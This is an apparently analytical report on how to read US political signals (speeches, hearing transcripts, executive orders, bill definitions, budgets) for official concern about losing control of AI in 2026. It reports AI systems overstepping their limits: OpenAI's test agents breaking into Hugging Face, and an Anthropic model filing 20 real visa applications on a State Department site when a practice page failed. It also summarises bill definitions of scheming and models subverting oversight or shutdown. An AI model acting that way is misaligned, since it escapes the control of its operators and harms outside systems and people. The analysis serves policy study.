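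Statements and schedules can differ widely, as they did among Republican leaders in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson called the issue a "top priority for me and for the Congress". He also said "we don't need everybody to panic right now" and argued that emergency regulation would cause the United States to lose the race with China. With four working days left before a six-week break, he scheduled only one AI bill, the narrow one on data centres. When Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session, he opposed it.

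Johnson got the industry meeting he had proposed on 29 September, when he and Trump met AI executives at the White House. Companies there signed a voluntary safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding". A leader who thought loss of control unlikely could easily host such a meeting. Giving up scarce time on the House floor would have been a bigger sacrifice for Johnson, and better evidence that he was worried.

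### What the president said

Trump came close to stating a probability in Ireland on 13 September, when he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He acknowledged that the government could put some guardrails in place, but he gave no details and kept returning to the need to beat China.

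These remarks are only weak evidence that Trump hadn't changed his mind, because he had reasons to play down the danger whatever he believed. He had an economic boom to defend and a summit with Xi Jinping coming up. Suppose he would have had a 60% chance of saying something like this if he had become more worried, and an 85% chance if he hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 60 divided by 85, or about 0.7, which would lower the estimated probability that he had become more worried from 20% to 15%.

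*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in early December Trump said of AI that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". This departs slightly from his usual line, but he said it in passing while defending his favourite word for the technology. As evidence that he is changing his mind, it deserves a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1 unless he repeats it or gives an agency matching instructions.

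### What the intelligence agencies wrote

A statute requires American intelligence agencies to publish an Annual Threat Assessment. Its publication therefore doesn't indicate that the government is changing its mind, but changes in its wording might. The 2026 edition came out in March, four months before the Hugging Face breach, so it is best used as a baseline for the next one.

The AI section of U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) refers to loss of control twice without using the phrase. The agencies wrote that it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". After describing military and intelligence uses, they added that these need careful engineering to "mitigate risk of AI autonomy". The rest of the section is mostly about American leadership, advanced chips and China's ambition to overtake the United States by 2030.

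Neither sentence contains an estimate. Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies give ranges, such as 15,000 to 28,000 for al-Qaeda's membership, and use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly". On control of AI, they say what people ought to do, but not how likely failure is or how it might happen. If next year's assessment says that AI agents will "probably" escape their operators' control in some setting, it will contain a judgement that the 2026 assessment doesn't.

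Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she spoke of keeping people in control of machines that may "threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She told senators that she was conveying the agencies' assessment, not her own opinions. But she didn't introduce this claim with "The IC assesses that" (IC means intelligence community), as she did many others. An analyst can't tell from the text whether the line was a shared judgement, a speechwriter's flourish or a hint of her own view.

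Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the assessment with earlier editions. In 2024 the agencies discussed AI's role in surveillance, fake content and the possible design of chemical weapons. In 2025 they concentrated on Russia's battlefield use and China's national strategy. In 2026 they gave AI far more prominence but no longer discussed AI-driven disinformation in any meaningful way. Defense One notes that the threat remained, but that the Republican Party and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts to counter it over the previous two years. Politics can shape what the agencies leave out, so if next year's edition doesn't mention loss of control, that won't show analysts have stopped worrying about it.

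### Statements against interest

A statement deserves more weight when the speaker had a reason not to make it. American courts use a similar idea when a speaker can't testify. They generally exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

A public statement usually damages a politician when it breaks with their party. Suppose a Republican in Congress had a 15% chance of calling for emergency action in September if they had become worried about loss of control, and a 3% chance if they hadn't. The call would be five times as likely from a worried Republican as from an unworried one. A Democrat might have had a 60% chance if worried and a 40% chance if not, because criticising Trump's inaction helped Democrats politically. The same call would be only 1.5 times as likely from a worried Democrat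 as from an unworried one, so it would be weaker evidence of worry.

Party labels can mislead, however, because some politicians habitually break with their party. Roll Call describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House, but he has attacked technology companies for years and in 2025 had co-sponsored a bill that mentioned loss of control. Luna had already defied Johnson that year over voting rules for new parents. It is better to compare a politician's remarks with what the same person said before. By that standard, one of the more interesting remarks of September was Johnson's concession that AI needed some guardrails so that it "doesn't run away", although the phrase is vague and he may have meant only fast progress.

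The ratios below are illustrative judgements about whether each person took loss of control more seriously than they did on 1 July 2026. They concern different people, so multiplying them would be wrong.

| Statement | Main reason for caution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego asks when people will no longer be able to interpret AI communication | A witness or aide may have suggested the question | 2 |
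| Hawley holds the hearing | He was already concerned in 2025 | 1.5 |
| Luna calls for a special session | She has defied her leaders before, and the call was about AI in general | 1.5 |
| Johnson wants guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away" | The wording is vague, and he opposed emergency action | 1.2 |
| Schumer demands a classified briefing | Misuse and China explain most of it | 1 |
| Trump says critics raise "things that won't happen" | He had reasons to say so anyway | 0.7 |
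| A senior Democrat privately calls Coxon wrong | Coxon's forecast was extreme, and milder ones may seem more plausible | 0.5 |

### Counting words in hearing records

Reading every hearing is slow, so researchers often search transcripts for particular terms and plot the totals over time. Published counts mostly track mentions of AI in general. Stanford University's AI Index, for example, reported in 2025 that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries had risen 21.3% in a year and ninefold since 2016. This is good evidence that legislators are paying attention to AI, but almost no evidence of what they think about losing control of it.

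A count aimed at loss of control needs narrower terms, such as "loss of control", "misaligned", "go rogue" and "resist shutdown". Each will still produce false matches. Aviation officials use "loss of control" for a common type of plane crash, and senators have talked about rogue states for decades. "Autonomous" is an even worse search term. In June 2026 a witness told a House hearing about agents that can "operate autonomously", but the testimony, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), was about hackers using such agents to automate their attacks. The transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* shows that the chair opened the hearing by saying it was about how AI is changing cybersecurity. Someone counting carelessly would treat this hearing as equivalent to the one on 30 September.

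An analyst can estimate how many of a search's matches are genuine by reading a random sample of them. Suppose a search finds 1,000 matches, and 35 of the 100 that the analyst checks are really about loss of control. The best estimate is 350 genuine mentions, with a margin of error from about 260 to 440. The analyst has to repeat the check for each period, because the share of false matches can change. If a search finds 50 matches in the spring, of which 60% are genuine, and 150 in the autumn, of which 20% are genuine, the raw count has tripled but the number of genuine mentions is 30 both times.

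Searches also miss relevant remarks. Gallego could easily have asked his question about AI communication without using any of the listed terms. To estimate how often this happens, the analyst should read a few transcripts in which the search found nothing.

The total also has to be compared with the number of hearings held, because Congress holds more in some months than others and almost none in the weeks before an election. The share of hearings with at least one genuine mention is usually a better measure than the number of mentions, since a single talkative member can produce dozens. It is best to choose the committees in advance and to count members and witnesses separately. When a witness such as Kokotajlo says "loss of control", he is telling senators what he thinks. If the two groups are counted together, a chair who invites more AI researchers will make it look as if the whole committee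 has changed its mind.

### When the government changes the word

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump presented the new term as more accurate because AI was already "super". He could have liked it for the same reason without ever having heard of loss of control, so the order itself is almost no evidence of a change of mind about that risk (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

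The order's effect on keyword counts is much larger. Before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. An official who used the word had probably been reading about the dangers of such a system. Now an agency may use it for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. Counts of the term in federal documents will therefore show a sudden rise that looks like growing concern, and a drop in uses of "artificial intelligence" may look like the government is losing interest in the technology.

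Giella reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, so the two series will shift at different times in different departments. The order doesn't bind Congress, but officials who testify there may use the new term. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and the meaning could shift again once agencies adopt one.

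To measure attention to the technology, an analyst can add together counts of the old and new terms. Uses of "SI" have to be checked, because government scientists already use it for the International System of Units. To measure concern about loss of control, it is safer to stop counting "superintelligence" in executive documents after 29 September and rely on terms for what a system does or what its operators can't do, such as resisting shutdown or escaping containment. Applying both the old and new lists of terms to documents from before the order shows how much the new method alone changes the total.

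### Whether attention lasts

Anthony Downs's 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in many problems rises and falls. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with optimism about solving the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. They gradually lose interest as they become discouraged, bored or absorbed by something else. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it did before the alarm, and the agencies and programmes created at the peak may survive.

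AI fits parts of this pattern. The July breach and the September warnings were the dramatic events, but Johnson and Trump almost immediately raised a downside of acting, warning of losing to China. An earlier wave of interest also faded. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and that Congress did little to follow it up. Downs expected interest to fade when most people didn't experience the problem themselves, but it may fade more slowly this time because AI agents could keep causing new incidents.

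Research on Congress gives some reason to take bursts of hearings seriously. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones followed issues such as nuclear power and pesticides over decades. They found that policy could stay stable for years and then change quickly once new committees took an interest and the tone of attention shifted. Most major laws have had hearings, because that is how Congress normally considers bills, but a hearing is far from enough to produce a law. Congress holds more than a thousand hearings in most years and passes only a few hundred laws every two years, many of them minor.

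A simple way to tell whether attention has lasted is to compare activity three and six months after an incident with activity before it. For the Hugging Face breach, the record could start with Senator Mark Warner's planned meeting with Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the week after OpenAI's disclosure (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Another such meeting in January, with no new incident to prompt it, would be better evidence of lasting interest than the first.

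Three months after the disclosure was 21 October, when House members were away campaigning. Six months after it is 21 January 2027, when a new Congress will barely have organised its committees. An analyst should therefore use windows of six to eight weeks when Congress is in session, around or soon after those dates.

Suppose the chosen committees discussed loss of control in 2 of 50 hearings before the breach (4%), 12 of 40 at the peak (30%) and 5 of 45 around the six-month mark (11%). Attention would have lost almost three-quarters of its rise but would still be nearly three times its original level. With so few hearings, the difference between two and five could be chance, so it helps to look at why the hearings were held and who took part. Five hearings would show little if they were prompted by a new hack and all led by senators who were already worried in 2025. Two hearings that nobody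 had to hold, in which members asked about containment for the first time, would be better evidence that opinion had shifted.

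## What agency mandates and bill texts reveal

A mandate is the set of written tasks and powers that a statute, order or charter gives an agency. It is harder to ignore than a hearing, which senators can leave without committing to anything. The agency has to do the work, usually by a certain date, and others can ask why if it is late.

Written tasks also get more review than speeches do. Agencies normally comment on a draft executive order before the president signs it, and each has reasons to strike out duties it doesn't want. If an instruction to test whether models resist shutdown gets through that process, several offices have at least tolerated it, whereas a line in a speech may be the work of one speechwriter. Changes between drafts can also show that somebody in the government wanted more than the final text includes and lost the argument. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order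 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Mandates and bill texts can mislead readers about what a government currently thinks. Staff copy wording from older bills, agencies miss deadlines, and a task can stay in an agency's mandate after everyone has stopped caring about it. A bill gives nobody a task until it passes, so before then it is evidence only about its supporters.

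### How to read a mandate

A reader can start with the list of risks, checking whether loss of control has its own entry or appears only as a kind of cyberattack or weapons risk. In a statute, the list is usually among the definitions, under a term such as "catastrophic risk" or "incident". In an executive order, it is more often in the opening statement of purpose or the instructions to agencies. When the wording is vague, it helps to ask whether the duty would still serve a purpose if every user were honest and there were no spies. For example, a duty to report agents that leave their test environment still would, but a duty to vet customers would not.

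Four practical details then show how much the authors meant it:

- a deadline
- a named official who must meet it
- access to models, including unreleased ones
- power to compel a company that refuses

A deadline and a named official make the work more likely to happen. But without access and the power to compel disclosure, the official will learn only what companies choose to share.

Like a large budget, these details show commitment but not which risk the government had in mind. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Order 14409 directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and treats AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector". The order's request for a month's access to unreleased models is serious, but a government worried only about hackers would make the same request,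 so the order is almost no evidence of concern about loss of control (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence that summer. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to chair the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

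The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window that closes around 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure; biosecurity, along with other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability".

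The third heading is the most interesting part of the announcement, because officials who feared only hackers and bioterrorists could have left it out. But its wording is vague. "Control" might mean keeping agents within their limits or deciding who may have the model, and "accountability" might mean only who pays for damage.

The task force's first case was an incident at Anthropic, which the company disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had never compromised its systems, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

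The task force responded that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force can pressure companies in other ways, since the government is a large customer and has other investigations under way, but its demand for disclosure isn't binding without a legal penalty.

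The task force put Michael in charge of a system through which companies will report incidents. Stan says it is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its own rules) and other issues. Unless the design changes, the visa applications that prompted the demand for disclosure would fall under "other issues", because they were not a breach, a hack or a jailbreak. A separate category for things that models do without instructions would be better evidence of a change of mind than anything the task force's leaders have said so far.

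The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is weaker evidence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

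Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), is more hopeful about this approach. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others take part. He may be right, but nobody can tell on the day of signing whether an accord will work. Industry lobbying would explain the accord in either case, since large developers already have internal controls and boards. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, now run a working group on the accord. If they turn its promises into tests that a company could fail, lobbying will become a less plausible explanation for it.

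Suppose the task force's leaders had a 50% chance of giving model control its own heading if they had become more worried about it, and a 25% chance if they hadn't. The 25% is fairly high because the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications made the subject awkward to leave out. The heading is then twice as likely if they were more worried, a ratio of 2. A first meeting without any discussion of rules might have had an 80% chance if they were more worried and a 95% chance if they weren't, a ratio of 0.84. Together, these ratios would raise the estimated chance that they had become more worried from 20% to about 30%. In early December, about ten weeks of the window remained, and the advisers' report could easily matter more than the heading or the meeting. A chapter on who is liable for AI products would lower the estimate, and a recommendation to test whether developers can shut down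 their own agents would raise it.

### A definition that leaves out attackers

On 16 October, the day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency. The document contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including notifying the government of incidents.

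Its most useful passage for a reader of mandates defines an "SI control incident" (SI is the government's new abbreviation for AI) as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the result is a security problem but not primarily a control incident.

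A footnote adds that in a cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An incident can be both, as at Hugging Face. It can also be a control incident only, for example when an agent makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission. The visa applications would clearly count as a control incident.

This standard is easier to meet than loss of control, because the operator might have been able to stop the agent at any moment. But it distinguishes the two fears more clearly than any speech made in Congress that autumn.

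The document's definition suggests a concern beyond misuse, because officials who cared only about misuse would have little reason to create a category of incident that excludes attackers. A sceptic could still call the document ordinary cybersecurity advice. Two of the three agencies work mainly on security or intelligence, and the text builds on existing cybersecurity standards throughout. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sealed environments in which companies test models. These facts explain why the document exists, but not why it defines the incidents this way.

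It is harder to tell whether the definition reflects a change of mind after 1 July 2026. NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, on 14 May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the resulting report, published in November, as covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The staff were therefore discussing unintended behaviour two months before the Hugging Face breach. A ratio of about 3 seems right for the claim that officials at these agencies take control failures seriously, and perhaps 1.5 for the claim that they take them more seriously than they did in June.

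### CAISI's names and tasks

CAISI has had several names in three years, and none reliably describes its work. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. That order gave three examples of what made a powerful model dangerous: it could help people make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. So a federal text listed loss of control as a danger three years before the "Rogue AI" hearing. But the word "Safety" in the institute's name didn't mean its staff worked mostly on control. One of its main publications was 2024 draft guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

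Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to look for foreign influence and hidden weaknesses in other countries' models. The subject of control, which that announcement seemed to drop, reappeared seven weeks later in the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan called for a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems, run by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help, and led to NIST's workshop on incidents.

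In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted to put CAISI into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. A statute would be a real commitment, because it would make the centre harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish or redirect. But a member worried about Chinese models could support the bill as readily as one worried about rogue agents, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of either concern. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, thought the centre would have too many responsibilities for the funding in the bill. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, then withdrew the amendment.

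Obernolte's other AI proposal gives CAISI a more detailed list of duties. It is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June that he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The first 16 duties include evaluating American and foreign models, detecting synthetic content and helping with international standards. One concerns safeguards against cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and threats to energy security. None of the 16 mentions loss of control.

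Two of the duties could still cover loss of control. CAISI would promote guidelines on interpretability, which the draft defines partly as people's ability to find the causes of deceptive or unintended behaviour in a model. It would also analyse audits that examine how AI companies manage "catastrophic risk", a term that includes models evading control. Civil servants could use these duties to justify working on loss of control, but none of the named duties requires them to.

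By October NIST was using a fourth name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of Trump's order on terminology. The NSA (2026) statement on the October guidance likewise refers to the agency's own "Super Intelligence Security Center". The new names carry no information about risk. An analyst tracking CAISI should file each document under the office that produced it, or the series will appear to end each time the office is renamed.

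### How the bills define loss of control

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 has the fullest definition. Its "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system that acts against its instructions, breaks rules set by its designers or operators, changes its own safety constraints, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues different goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The bill has separate entries for "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its real abilities, and for the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists. This much detail about what a model might do by itself suggests that the two senators were not thinking only of misuse.

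However, the definition is broad enough to include minor failures, such as a customer-service chatbot breaking its operator's rules by offering an unauthorised discount. It may also include some of the misuse that the October guidance excludes, because a model that a criminal has jailbroken has arguably broken its designers' rules.

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act also uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", which Reuters describes as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. Taken literally, that could include a hacker using the model in an attack. Lieu describes the bill's purpose more narrowly, as dealing with a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The remedy also suggests that he and Moran were thinking about the model itself. The Department of Homeland Security could shut down models that endanger life or the economy, but that would be an odd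 first response to a criminal who can switch to another model.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft defines two terms that cover loss of control. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A "critical safety incident" has no such threshold and includes theft of a model, failure of its safeguards and "loss of control of such model".

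The draft's definitions don't include "loss of control." Courts usually assume that each item in a statutory list adds something, and the draft lists theft separately, so "loss of control" presumably covers more than theft of the model. The agency, and then judges, would have to decide how much more.

The draft also sets a forgiving standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Under that wording, someone who thinks advanced AI will cure most diseases could accept a sizeable risk of losing control of it.

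The thresholds and the phrase about evading control closely follow a California law, SB 53, so they are weaker evidence of what Obernolte and Trahan believe. Both lawmakers also want to replace many state AI laws with federal ones, and adopting California's definitions makes that easier to defend. They did choose to keep the entry on control, though. I would put the ratio for that choice at about 1.5 if the draft had come after the breach, but it came seven weeks earlier and can't be a reaction to it.

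Four cases from 2026 and earlier show how much these definitions differ. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and a lawyer could dispute several of them.

| Does it count as a failure of control? | October guidance | Hawley-Blumenthal | Kill Switch Act | Obernolte-Trahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses a model against the Monterrey water utility | No | Arguably | Arguably | Probably not |
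| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Spies steal a model and run it themselves | No | Probably not | Probably not | No, theft is separate |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead apply based on what a system can do, before anything went wrong. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that these traits are broad enough for the bill to criminalise today's AI.

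Fear of hackers alone doesn't easily explain a ban on building a system. But Sanders had been warning for at least a year that AI would destroy jobs and enrich billionaires, and a ban would also address those concerns. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. A bill with that ban would be stronger evidence of concern about losing control, because fear of job losses explains it less well.

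| Proposal | Trigger | Agency | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Release of a model trained with very large computing power | Department of Energy | Demand code, data and the model itself; block release; fine at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025, referred to committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "loss-of-control scenario" | Department of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown | Proposed July 2026 |
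| Great American AI Act | Training a model above a computing threshold | CAISI, with licensed private auditors | Transparency duties and audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or its "precursor" traits | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban systems, pause development | Introduced September 2026 |

Six House members from both parties offered a fifth approach on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Reuters reports that their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. "Security" could mean preventing a model from escaping or preventing someone from stealing it. The audit checklist would determine which risks the audits cover, and the bill's supporters don't have to agree on that checklist in advance.

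### The defence acts

Members of Congress use the annual defence authorisation act to give the Pentagon new tasks. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must propose policy for adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), and for reducing their risks. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

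This mandate is strong on deadlines and senior responsibility, but it gives the committee no power over AI companies. It also predates the Hugging Face breach, so it belongs in the baseline. The report will be a better signal, because the assignment is so broad that including a chapter on keeping control of the Pentagon's own agents would be a choice.

In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed going further in the act for fiscal 2027. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who would run war games on AGI crises and write plans for responding to them. The Pentagon would send Congress a report within 180 days and every year after that.

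The amendment covers loss of control, though not prominently. It directs the officer to define levels of AGI by their most important capabilities, including "model autonomy, strategic deception" and the ability to help build more powerful AI. Standards for the initiative's staff would include expertise in safety and alignment research, and generals and admirals would learn about "control challenges relevant to military applications".

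Competition with China takes up far more space. The amendment would create a unit to monitor Chinese progress, a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes and research into countermeasures. It would also have the Pentagon consider building AGI itself in a secure project. Even "strategic deception" is ambiguous, since a military might fear that ability in its own models or want to use it against an enemy.

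Rivalry with China therefore explains most of the amendment, but not why an admiral should learn about alignment. An amendment filed with the Rules Committee has no force unless it is included in the final act. If this one is, the analyst should compare the two versions to see whether the words about control and alignment remain, since they would be easy to cut without many members noticing.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

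Governments can also use existing powers to act on a new fear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

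The FTC is stronger than the Super Intelligence Force on two of the four practical details. It can compel companies to produce documents and people to answer questions, and a court can enforce its demands. But its mandate doesn't mention loss of control. Its lawyers have to show that a company misled consumers, or caused them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

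Ordinary consumer protection is therefore a strong rival explanation. The FTC had already demanded information from several chatbot companies in 2025 about risks to children. A company that advertises its models as safe and then has a string of accidents is a natural target for the agency, as a carmaker would be. "Safety incidents" can also mean a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself, which is unrelated to agents escaping a test. The request for privacy policies also fits this explanation well, and it has little to do with concern about control.

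The Hugging Face breach is harder to bring under consumer law, because it began in an internal test and the immediate victim was another company. Lawyers could still argue that OpenAI had deceived its customers about its safeguards. But if investigators use the subpoenas to ask how long OpenAI took to notice what its agents were doing, or whether Anthropic can stop an unreleased model, they are investigating more than misleading advertising.

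If FTC officials had become more worried about loss of control, the chance of an investigation like this one might have been 40%. If they hadn't, it might have been 30%, because they had many other reasons to investigate. The ratio is about 1.3, which raises a 20% estimate that they had become more worried to 25%. A settlement would be more informative, because the FTC often uses settlements to impose specific duties that last for years. An order about privacy notices and advertising would support the view that the investigation was about consumer protection. An order requiring a company to prove regularly that it can contain its own agents would be very hard to explain as consumer protection, and it would also be binding.

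## Following the money and the staff

An agency can have more tasks than its staff can do. When members of the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI in June 2026, they gave the centre extra work on AI agents, interpretability and AI systems that do AI research by themselves, but left its proposed funding unchanged. All three subjects bear on loss of control, but the centre will need funding to work on them.

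### From request to outlay

Federal money passes through five stages: the president's budget request, authorisation, appropriation, spending plan and outlay. In April 2026 the administration requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, the year that began on 1 October. A request shows what the White House was willing to put in writing, but Congress often ignores it. The same budget proposed ending a $175 million programme for small manufacturers, and House appropriators funded it in full.

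An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme and usually sets how much Congress may give it. It is harder to get than a request, because both chambers have to pass it, but it provides no money. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. It has only cleared a committee so far, which makes it weaker evidence than a law. CAISI has operated without an authorisation, because Congress can fund an office it has never authorised.

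An appropriation lets the agency spend, and concern starts to cost money at this stage because CAISI is funded from the same bill as prisons, weather satellites and the FBI. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, by fedbudgetguy, records that the fiscal 2026 bill passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and that Trump signed it on 23 January. Hardly any of those 479 supporters can have been thinking about CAISI, which got about one dollar in every 7,800, so its line in the bill is evidence of what the few appropriators and staff who wrote it think.

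The agency then draws up a spending plan, which the White House reviews. At this point officials have to choose between projects that a statute or speech could mention together. The plan can come very late. In mid-June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) still listed the fiscal 2026 plan as under review, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

An outlay is money that has left the Treasury. It is the strongest evidence of the five because nobody can cancel, delay or divert it anymore. Agencies do sometimes delay or redirect money, or fail to spend it, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about this.

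Each stage between a budget request and a payment gives stronger evidence that officials are serious, but the evidence also gets older. Officials prepared the fiscal 2027 request before April 2026, and some of the money may not go out until 2028. We could learn a good deal from a payment that year about what officials wanted two years earlier, but little about what they will do next.

### Where the purpose is written

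An appropriations bill often gives one sum for a large account without saying how to spend it. The details are in a committee report, which explains one chamber's version, or in a joint explanatory statement, which explains the final one. For example, the joint statement for fiscal 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The $10 million is only a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI $4 million and still followed the instructions.

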